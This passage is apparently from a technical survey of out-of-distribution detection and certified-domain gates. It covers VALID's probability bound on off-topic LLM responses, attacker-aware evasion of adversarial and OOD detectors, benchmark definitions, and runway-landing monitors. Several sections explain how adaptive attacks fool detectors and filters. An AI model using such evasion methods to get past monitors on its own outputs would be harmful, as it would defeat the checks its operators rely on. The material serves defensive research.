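The steering proof for Audi's network limited the output whatever the road looked like. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to language models. Its example is a health chatbot that an attacker tries to use for help with tax fraud. The method limits the probability of each off-topic response under every possible prompt, instead of deciding which prompts belong to the domain.

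Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the domain. The guide gives each response y a probability G(y) without reading the prompt. The main model gives it a probability L(y|x) given the prompt x. VALID works as follows:

1. Sample a response y of N tokens (words or parts of words) from the main model.
2. Return it if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a chosen threshold.
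3. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and then decline to answer.

For any prompt, the probability that the system returns y is therefore at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The bound holds because the system can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances to sample y. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to produce y, but the prompt has no effect on G(y), so L(y|x) becomes too large to pass the test in step 2.

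Suppose an off-topic response has ten tokens, and the main model gives each a probability of 0.1 while the guide gives each 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the limit is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If the guide gave each token 0.05, as it might for an on-topic response, the limit would be about 10⁻⁷. Only the on-topic response would pass the test.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with a main model of 8 billion parameters and a guide of 184 million. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the off-topic responses. At the threshold that best separated medical from off-topic responses, VALID rejected 99% of the off-topic responses and 1% of the medical ones. Stronger guarantees need a stricter threshold. To limit every off-topic response in the test set to a probability of 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of the medical responses. On a benchmark that counts an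 answer only if it is correct and VALID accepts it, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

Unlike a ball certificate, this guarantee covers every prompt, however unusual, but it applies to only one response at a time. Emde and colleagues calculate that a system answering ten requests a second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to give at most one off-topic response a year. This calculation holds for a single response with fixed wording. If the same forbidden advice can be worded in a million ways, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the combined limit is 10⁻³, which allows one such response every 100 seconds. The researchers explain that they cannot add up the limits over all forbidden responses because there are far too many to list. They instead report the highest limit found in a finite test set.

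Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, VALID may accept some answers to questions outside the domain. For example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer from a tax chatbot to a question about filing a return, but VALID may also accept it when a user asks how often to shower.

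## False acceptance under deliberate attack

Most detectors have no proven limit on their score, so the evidence on how well they withstand an attacker comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker. Two kinds of attack can cause a false acceptance.

In a disguise attack, the kind that GOOD and ProoD are trained to resist, the adversary slightly changes an input from outside the domain so that the gate accepts it. For the landing system, the adversary could alter the camera image of a 4.5-degree approach until the gate treats it as normal. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters the camera feed of a car that should slow down in fog, so that the detector misses the fog.

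The other adversary starts with an input inside the certified domain and changes it into an adversarial example, which makes the network give a wrong answer. The attack works only if the gate accepts the changed input. If the network is certified to answer correctly throughout the domain, any input that makes it err must lie outside the domain, so accepting an adversarial example is also a false acceptance.

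A gate can resist one of these adversaries but fail against the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, some from two inside classes and some from outside. A network trained against attacks on the inside points classified all altered inside points correctly, but still accepted some altered outside points. Training against attacks on the outside points protected those but left the inside points vulnerable, and only a network trained against both attacks withstood both.

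### Testing against an attacker who knows the gate

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten published detectors of adversarial examples and bypassed all of them. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know evaded it every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

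An attacker can compute a detector's score and try to influence it. Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute in the same way, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original. A test in which the attacker ignores the detector therefore gives little evidence about its security.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) gives an example of an attack on the wrong target. The designers of OSAD, a detector trained to resist attacks, had tested it with images altered to fool its classifier. Its AUC is 0.81 when the inside images are attacked this way, almost the same as the 0.83 without an attack. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered the images to fool the detector itself, the AUC fell to 0.54.

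### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an adversarial example is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an input at distance ε if it classifies the unaltered input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects. The theorem states that if a detector is robust at distance ε on some share of inputs, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. The classifier works as follows:

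1. Run the detector. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose each input is a single number, with unaltered inputs of class A at 2 and those of class B at 8. The detector answers A below 3 and B above 7, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 4, because an attacker who moves a class A input by 4, to 6, only gets it rejected. If the attacker instead moves a class A input by 2, to 4, the detector rejects it, so the classifier searches from 2 to 6. The only accepted numbers in that range are below 3, where the detector answers A, so the classifier correctly returns A.

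The same proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original input is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input and therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong class. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

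A second theorem proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. The option to reject therefore doubles the distance at which robustness is possible. In the example, a detector can be robust at any distance below 6, but no classifier can be robust at distance 3, because an attacker could move inputs of both classes to 5.

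The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255 (four of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness), there are about 10²⁹³¹ possible images, and no known method searches them reliably for an arbitrary neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but the network still makes errors on new ones. Nobody has proved that more computation would not help, so the argument is a reason for suspicion but not a refutation.

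### The claims of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing the share of images on which each was claimed to be robust at ε with the share on which the best classifier of the time was robust at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a more robust classifier than any then known, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

One CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 was supposedly robust on 75% of images at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. A detector from 2021 had a 20% false-alarm rate, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlap, it would be robust on 56% of images at a distance of 4, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best one managed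 10%. The 2021 detector's designers also reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed such changes can often turn one digit into another.

The margin is sometimes narrower. One of the 12 claimed at least 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. But most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later defeated several of the 14. Detectors with proven robustness show no such discrepancy. A certified CIFAR-10 detector was provably robust on 37% of images at 8/255, and a certified classifier was provably robust on 39% at 4/255.

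The theorem covers only adversarial examples made from inside inputs, because it assumes that each input has a correct class to recover and outside inputs have none. It also excludes attacks that paste a patch onto the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Experiments are needed to determine how well gates resist disguise attacks.

### The 2022 tests of disguised images

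Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked existing detectors directly, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the inside images and eight other collections as the outside images. The table shows the average AUC for CIFAR-10 when only the outside images are altered. For networks that can use several scores, it shows the score that did best at 8/255.

| Detector | No attack | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
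|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, a large pretrained network | 0.995 | 0.571 | 0.495 |
| OpenGAN, trained with generated outside examples | 0.971 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.699 | 0.554 |
| ALOE, trained on attacked inside and outside images | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.606 |
| HAT, a classifier trained on attacked inside images | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.648 |
| ATD, the researchers' own method | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 |

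The two detectors that performed best without an attack did worse than guessing when attacked at 8/255. The paper's main finding, that almost all earlier defences are worse than random, applies when the attacker alters the inside images as well. In that case, the best earlier defence had an AUC of 0.415, and ATD had 0.693. The results in the table are more relevant to false acceptance, and they show that the defences trained on attacked images stayed somewhat above 0.5.

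ATD takes its features from a network trained to resist attacks. A discriminator learns to separate inside images from real outside images and from outside features that a generator produces. It trains on attacked versions of both sets of real images. The researchers tested ATD with 100 attack steps and the earlier detectors with only 10, but more steps made little difference for the two earlier defences they checked. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, lowered ATD's AUC only from 0.862 to 0.861. With CIFAR-100 as the inside data, ATD scored 0.739 under attack.

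Azizmalayeri and colleagues report no false-acceptance rates, and an AUC of 0.862 is too low to guarantee any limit on the FPR95.

### False-acceptance rates in 2025 and 2026

Lyons Keenan and colleagues do report the FPR95. They tested their own method, HALO, and six earlier ones with CIFAR-10 as the inside data, the same network design for most methods and an attack adapted to each detector. HALO penalises any change in the network's output under attack, for inside and outside training images alike. These are the averages over their six outside sets:

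| Detector | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, disguise attack up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 14% | 100% |
| ATOM | 15% | 75% |
| TRADES, a classifier trained on attacked inside images | 67% | 78% |
| ALOE | 61% | 74% |
| OSAD | 54% | 68% |
| ATD | 38% | 55% |
| HALO | 36% | 55% |

Even the best detectors accept more than half of the disguised images. An attacker who tries five different starting images has about a 98% chance of getting at least one past HALO, if the attempts are independent. HALO resists attack better than Outlier Exposure, but it accepts more unaltered images from outside the domain (36% compared with 14%).

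ATD matches HALO's average only because it accepts so few disguised handwritten digits (1.3%). On the other five sets it accepts between 55% and 77%, and HALO accepts fewer on each. ATD's average AUC under attack was 0.72, lower than in 2022. The outside sets were different, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues had removed the advantage of ATD's original feature network, which had learned from extra images that the other methods did not have. When ATD and HALO could both use such images, each averaged 0.80.

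Detection is harder with larger sets of inside images. With CIFAR-100 inside, HALO's AUC under attack was between 0.43 and 0.57, about as good as guessing. The best result was HALO's AUC of 0.983 under attack, with German traffic signs inside and pictures of textures outside. However, that AUC only guarantees an FPR95 of at most 33%, and textures look very little like traffic signs.

Retraining a network against attacks takes a lot of computation, so Stoica and colleagues developed their noise-based detector, ROSS, for existing networks. They tested it on the same six outside sets. With changes of 8/255, the best version of ROSS accepted 82% of disguised images, while seven existing detectors accepted between 99.5% and 99.99%. With changes of 2/255, the best version of ROSS accepted 51% and the standard confidence score accepted 93%.

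Adding more noise makes ROSS harder to attack but worse at rejecting outside images when there is no attack. In one version, at the lowest noise level, an attack of size 8/255 raised the FPR95 from 32% to 96%. At the highest level, the same attack raised it only from 82% to 84%, but the detector already accepted most outside images without an attack.

Papers also differ in how they combine results. *HALO* gives a separate figure for each direction of attack, whereas *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports averages over six conditions, five with different attacks and one with none. An average like this covers more attacks but can hide the worst one. If a detector accepts 40% of outside images in five conditions and 100% in the sixth, its average is 50%, but an attacker would choose the sixth.

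### Vision-language models and prompt filters

Newer detectors use a vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on captioned pictures to match images with text. A simple gate of this kind compares an image with the names of the inside classes and accepts it if one of them fits well enough. Lee, Cao and colleagues found that these detectors work well despite common image noise but are highly sensitive to how the text is phrased (*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, 2025).

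Resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out in the score, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. CLIP itself is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and retraining it on attacked images only partly fixes this. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports signs that a model retrained this way overfits to the dataset used.

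Vision-language models have also been used to detect adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier vision-language detectors mainly address unfamiliar inputs, and proposes one for adversarial images. With some of its text prompts, the detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) separates clean images from most kinds of attacked image. It does worst against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for very small changes. As with the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked, success against an attack counts as robustness only if the attack was also designed to evade the detector.

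The false-acceptance rates in the table come from detectors built on image classifiers, so they can't be applied to vision-language gates or to filters that screen prompts for a language model. Someone attacking a prompt filter doesn't need to stay close to an original text, since any rewording that gets the same help will do. A limit on the size of a change, like 8/255 for images, has no obvious equivalent for prompts. VALID, the method of Emde and colleagues, avoids the problem because its limit on each response holds for every prompt.

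### Successful and failed attacks

Every successful attack produces an input that the gate wrongly accepts, so the attack's success rate is a lower bound on the gate's worst-case error for changes of the size tested. On the six test sets, HALO's worst-case FPR95 at 8/255 is at least 55%.

A failed attack doesn't put an upper bound on the false acceptance rate, because a different attack might have succeeded. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked one version of HALO in three ways, using photographs of house numbers as the images outside the domain. The detector's AUC was 0.90 against an attack that used only its output, 0.90 against images made to fool ATD, and 0.82 against an attack with full access to HALO. A tester who had tried only the first two attacks would have overestimated the detector.

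The same caution applies to ROSS. Its main tests attack the underlying score, without the noise and the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on the complete detector, which produced an FPR95 about 7 percentage points lower. This shows that the second attack was not the best possible one, because the best attack on the complete detector must do at least as well as one that ignores part of it. Stoica and colleagues, however, take the result as a sign that their main tests were strong enough.

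If an attack fails on 1,000 randomly chosen images, a tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar images. But testing more images with that attack wouldn't show how often other attacks succeed. An upper bound that covers untested attacks requires a proof, such as those behind ProoD and PQ learning. Even then, an attacker who can paint markings on the runway can make larger changes than ProoD's bound covers.

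## False acceptance under natural change

A gate can accept an input from outside the certified domain even when no attacker is involved. Cheng and colleagues gave their digit classifier 10,000 unaltered pictures of clothing. A gate that accepts every input classified with a probability of at least 0.95 would have accepted about 4,000 of them.

The probabilities come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class's logit and divides the results by their total. They always add up to 1, so a picture of a shoe still gets a full set of digit probabilities. If one digit's logit is about 5.2 above each of the others, that digit gets a probability of about 0.95.

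Dividing all the logits by 3 flattens the probabilities. In the tutorial, applying a threshold of 0.6 after this step rejected many of the clothing images with little effect on the digits. But those settings suit this pair of datasets, and engineers rarely know which out-of-domain inputs a gate will receive.

### Kinds of detector

Detectors that reuse an existing network differ in what they measure:

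- Confidence detectors use the highest softmax probability.
- Energy detectors use the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, which preserves the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −3, but the energy scores are about 10 and 5.
- Feature-distance detectors measure how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how the features vary together, so the accepted region around each average is an ellipsoid.
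- Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest stored training examples. They assume no particular shape but, as Yahiaoui and colleagues point out, they have to keep those examples available.
- Text-label detectors are the CLIP-style gates described earlier. Some compare the image not only with the names of the inside classes but also with "negative labels", the names of things outside the domain, and reject it if those fit better.

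### How a benchmark defines "outside"

A benchmark declares one dataset to be inside and several others to be outside. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, describe the collection that most recent papers use, and divide the outside sets into near and far:

| Inside images | Near outside sets | Far outside sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
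| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | Plants (iNaturalist), textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR sets, "near" means that the images also show single objects. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that definition, so the researchers grouped its outside sets by how hard they were to detect. Part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore follows from how the groups were defined.

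Datasets with no class names in common can still contain the same objects. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the places set because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also excluded some older outside sets whose images had obvious processing artefacts, since a detector could score well by recognising them.

In OpenOOD, the class of the object determines whether an image counts as inside or outside. A blurred photograph of a dog is inside if dogs are an inside class, and separate tests add such images to the inside set. Guérin and colleagues counted blurred and brightened photographs as outside, so accepting that same photograph would be an error in their evaluation but correct in OpenOOD.

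FPR95 also has two meanings. It is usually a false-acceptance rate, as defined earlier. Zhang and colleagues treat outside images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of inside images rejected when the gate rejects 95% of outside ones. Of the two detectors compared earlier on 20 inside and 10 outside inputs, detector A has an FPR95 of 80% in the usual sense and 10% in the reversed sense, while detector B has 10% and 80%. All rates below use the usual sense.

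### Current rates for near and far images

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier pretrained on many more images than ImageNet-1k contains. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models that had no training on the inside images. One of its detectors, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names. The table averages the published rates over the outside sets in each OpenOOD group.

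| Inside images | Network and detector | Near images accepted | Far images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EVA02-L, best detector for each outside set | 25% | 9% |
| ImageNet | PE-Core with MCM | 78% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | PE-Core with MCM | 19% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PE-Core with MCM | 58% | 24% |

The EVA02-L rates are best-case figures, because the researchers picked the best detector separately for each outside set, while an operator has to choose one before knowing what will arrive. Even within the far group, the rates range from 1.2% for plants to 21% for textures.

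Detection of near images has improved. Zhang and colleagues' best near AUC on ImageNet was 0.82, with a much smaller network, while EVA02-L averages 0.95 on the same two sets. But at 0.95, the check still accepts a quarter of the near images.

Text-label detectors are also better at identifying inputs far from the domain than inputs near it. With CIFAR-10 as the domain, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an AUC of 1.000 against handwritten digits and 0.918 against CIFAR-100.

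Contaminated test sets make gates look worse than they are, because correctly accepting an inside image mislabelled as outside counts as a false acceptance. For the 11 older outside sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in full, the lowest false acceptance rates average 23%. On a pool of hand-checked images from the same sets, the lowest rate is 12%. The pool weights the sets differently, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

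### Outside images within ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators checked these again using image searches and a language model. They found that 962 belonged to one of the thousand classes and that 655 showed something else, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled as an electric ray. They could not agree on a label for the other 980.

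The 655 outside images had passed a human check when ImageNet was first assembled, so they resemble inside images in content and style. The best combination of trained classifier and detector accepted 64% of them. Text-label detectors did better when a language model named about 20 similar but different things for each inside class, but the best still accepted 51%. With 655 images, sampling error is at most about four percentage points.

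When the researchers used the correct names of the outside objects as negative labels, the best model's rate fell to 6%. The network's features were good enough to separate the images, but only with a list of what was outside, and engineers cannot list inputs that nobody has anticipated. The test also leaves out the 980 images that people could not classify, but a gate in operation has to decide on such images too.

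### Rankings that change with the domain

In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the best detector on ImageNet is also the best elsewhere, which would let engineers choose one from a leaderboard. They used 17 inside datasets and seven detectors, all based on the vision-language model CLIP. MaxLogit uses the highest similarity to any class name, without softmax, and NegLabel adds thousands of negative labels from WordNet, a lexical database. These are some of the false-acceptance rates they measured.

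| Inside images | MCM | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| 200 kinds of bird | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 56% | 51% | 35% | 37% |

(The average leaves out one dataset of textures, because the outside images included some of the same textures.)

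Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average false acceptance rate, but it accepts almost every outside image when ImageNet is inside. NegLabel is the best of the seven detectors on ImageNet and the worst on digits. Every detector's rate exceeds 80% on at least one dataset. The satellite row is especially striking because the outside images were ordinary photographs of plants, objects and textures, which are easy to tell apart from satellite images.

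The researchers explain the reversals by the level and sharpness of the similarities. Level is how well the best class name fits the image, and sharpness is how far that name stands out from the others. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three names, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so MCM gives both images the same score, while MaxLogit gives them 0.30 and 0.20.

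Images from outside the domain match bird names weakly, so the overall level of similarity separates them well, but MCM discards it. With ImageNet's thousand names, how sharply an image matches one name over the others is more informative. Satellite images match no name sharply even when they are inside the domain, so MCM has almost nothing to measure. NegLabel is supposed to adapt its negative labels to the inside classes, but about 90% of the labels it chose for other domains were the same as those it chose for ImageNet.

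Changing the network can hurt a detection method just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH, which removes or rescales parts of the network's features, had the highest AUC of any method they tested on ImageNet's far out-of-distribution sets, at 0.96 with a ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH did worse than guessing on the same sets with a Swin-T network, with AUCs of 0.42 to 0.47.

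De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper that accepts an image only if its original score, level and sharpness are all typical of inside images. On five inside datasets with CLIP, it reduced the average false-acceptance rate for MCM from 43% to 31%. But in a wider test, it raised the rate in 55 of 135 combinations of detector, network and dataset, once by 16 percentage points. They recommend retesting a detector whenever the inside domain or the network changes.

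#### A similarity test that accepts almost everything

The same paper examines the four far sets traditionally used with ImageNet: plants, textures and two collections of scenes. The researchers stored CLIP features for 25,000 ImageNet images, 25 from each class. They scored other images by their similarity to the closest stored one and set the threshold to accept 95% of the remaining ImageNet images. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in each far set also passed.

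A gate that accepted 95% of inputs at random would do about as well. One picture of an igloo was in both ImageNet and an outside set. But De la Jara and colleagues do not claim that duplicates are common or that nothing can separate the datasets. The best detector on EVA02-L accepted only 1.2% of images from the same plant collection. The experiment shows that an image labelled "far" is not necessarily far away under the measure a particular gate uses.

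### A trained class labelled as outside

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), the second July 2026 study, first tested a detector that switches off parts of a network and measures how its internal representation of the input changes. On scanned documents, with memos as the outside class, the AUC was 0.326. The detector looked broken because a memo got a more inside-like score than an inside document about two-thirds of the time.

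The detector was right, because the network had been trained on memos and the detector had been fitted to those same memos as examples of inside documents. When Balachandran deleted memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detector, the AUC rose to 0.911. With the original network, but with memos replaced by advertisements, a class it had never been trained on, the AUC was 0.936.

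When this mistake occurs, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples from inside and outside the domain separates the leaked class almost perfectly, while detectors that use only the inside data do badly. Balachandran's rule flags a leak when the classifier's AUC is at least 0.95 and the best detector's is below 0.65. In 52 image tests, the rule found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

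Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. The rule flagged only one, with CIFAR-100 inside and CIFAR-10 outside. That pair is hard because CIFAR-10's broad classes cover much of the same subject matter as CIFAR-100's narrower ones, but it contains no leak. The standard benchmarks therefore seem to be free of this error, which is most likely when somebody builds a new test by relabelling one of their own classes.

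Detection was still difficult after the leak was corrected. On newsgroup posts, with Mac hardware posts held out as the outside class, the supervised classifier had an AUC of 0.88, while the best detector had only 0.60. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that features learned for classification do not measure membership.

### Different changes, similar scores

Knowing that an input is outside may not be enough to choose a response. A dirty lens needs cleaning, while a new kind of aircraft on the runway needs a human decision. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) treated CIFAR-10 images as inside and compared the scores of several kinds of outside image, including flipped photographs, adversarial images, butterflies and digits. Standard detectors separated most of them from the inside images, but the scores of the different outside kinds overlapped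 heavily with one another. Flipped and adversarial images scored closest to the inside images.

They also prove that, for any single score that gives the same value to different inputs, at least two different outside distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the inside inputs. Suppose inside inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the score is the distance from zero. A faulty sensor that makes every value positive leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, as does one that makes every value negative. A gate that accepts 95% of inside inputs therefore also accepts 95% of the inputs from either faulty sensor.

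Jaziri and colleagues therefore add noise to an image, remove it with a diffusion model and take several measurements during the process. Together, these measurements identify the kind of change better than a single score does. But the construction in their proof also works against a set of measurements, unless the set determines the input completely.

### Outside labels and the network's mistakes

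Even a gate that matched a benchmark's labels perfectly would miss many of the network's errors, as Guérin and colleagues showed with a simulated detector. The share it misses depends on how common outside inputs are. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary test images. A perfect outside detector catches 94% of the mistakes if half of all inputs show new classes of object, on which the network is always wrong, but only 14% if one input in a hundred does, because most mistakes are then on inside images. Benchmarks usually contain thousands of outside images, so their share of outside inputs is much closer to half than a well-run system's would be.

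The labels also cause unnecessary rejections. A perfect outside detector would reject every brightened photograph, including the many that the network still classifies correctly.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 combinations of network and outside set. The monitors ranked differently when judged on detecting outside images than when judged on catching the network's mistakes. Henzinger and colleagues' boxes were clearly the most cautious monitor at catching mistakes, but not at detecting outside images. Building the boxes without the training images the network had misclassified raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in unnecessary rejections.

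A network that estimates a runway's position cannot be expected to give an exactly correct answer, so Dario and colleagues define the model scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. They describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting inputs outside that scope.

### Boundaries that engineers draw

The edge of a certified domain usually doesn't separate classes of object. The runway, camera and weather can all be the same on both sides of the landing cone's 3.8-degree limit. No OpenOOD set tests this kind of edge. The near images in OpenOOD show different objects from the inside images, and gates still accept between 19% and 78% of them (see the table of current rates). There is no reason to expect a lower rate for a slightly steeper approach to the same runway.

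The false-acceptance rate at the edge of the certified domain is predictable without a benchmark. A small change in angle usually changes the image, and therefore the score, only slightly. If a gate accepts 95% of approaches at 3.79 degrees, it will accept close to 95% at 3.81. A stricter threshold lowers both figures. For a given threshold, the false-acceptance rate can fall only as the aircraft gets further outside the domain. How quickly it falls depends on whether the score responds to the angle, which a classifier's features may not retain.

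Larger changes, such as the wrong camera or a runway hidden by smoke, are more like a benchmark's far sets, but the false acceptance rates for those sets vary too much between domains to transfer. Blur is a worse case because an OpenOOD test that includes blurred images counts them as inside, so detectors score higher for accepting them, while a proof with a fixed pixel budget may exclude the same images. Engineers who chose the detector with the best score on that test could be choosing the one most likely to accept blurred images that the proof doesn't cover.

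The useful measurement is the acceptance rate at known distances outside the actual boundary, such as 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5 degrees, and at increasing levels of blur or fog. Some tests of runway detection do this with image corruptions. If an exact position check handles the angle, the detector only has to deal with what the position sensor cannot measure, such as a smeared lens, and its false-acceptance rate has to come from images taken through smeared lenses.

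## Trials in aircraft and on the road

Dario and colleagues used three gates with a network that draws a box around the runway in a camera image. One gate checks the aircraft's position exactly, and two learned gates check for problems that can't be detected from the position. The researchers trained the network on only the 64% of synthetic images that lay inside the landing cone.

Besides the cone, the written operational design domain (ODD) requires that the runway have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and that the aircraft land in clear daylight without fog or rain. But the records that accompany the images contain only position, attitude and an estimated time of day, so the exact check covers only the cone's six limits.

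### Three gates in series

The system uses the network's answer only if three gates accept the image, one after another:

1. The position gate compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply these values in flight. In the experiment they came from the image records, so they had no sensor error.
2. The appearance gate computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its grey values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
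3. The feature gate runs after the network has processed the image. It uses boxes of neuron values, like the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, built only from runways that the network detected correctly.

Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least 70% of the area they cover together. Three metrics then describe a gate, each as a share of all test images:

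- Safety gain is the share of images that the network gets wrong and the gate rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the gate accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the gate rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. All three metrics measure a gate's performance against the model scope, so residual hazard is not the false-acceptance rate for a certified domain.

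The ordinary test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Gates in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Position and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

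Together the gates cut the images that were accepted but handled wrongly from 20.2% to 10.5% of the test set, but they also rejected 31.1% of the test set that the network had handled correctly. Much of the improvement comes from accepting fewer images. The gates rejected 40.8% of the test set, and rejecting that many at random would have left 12.0% wrong. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the gates accepted.

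The feature gate was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected had wrong outputs. The figure was about 22% for the other two gates, barely above the 20.2% expected from random rejection.

About a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone, and the network was right on 78% of those, compared with 80% of the images inside it. A position gate for a domain limited to the cone should reject every image outside it, although the metric penalizes the gate for rejecting images the network got right.

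Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors still leave a system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### Heavy noise and frosted blur

The researchers then altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The position records stayed the same, so the position gate could not detect the changes. The table shows how the appearance gate performed on its own. The middle column adds its safety gain and availability cost.

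| Images | Network wrong | Gate rejects | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19% | 16.1% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40% | 15.3% |
| Moderate fog | 26.1% | 79% | 6.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 19% | 32.7% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 72% | 12.4% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% |

Heavy noise is easy to detect because it makes neighbouring pixels differ everywhere, which produces far more edges than any training image has. Defocus blur removes edges instead.

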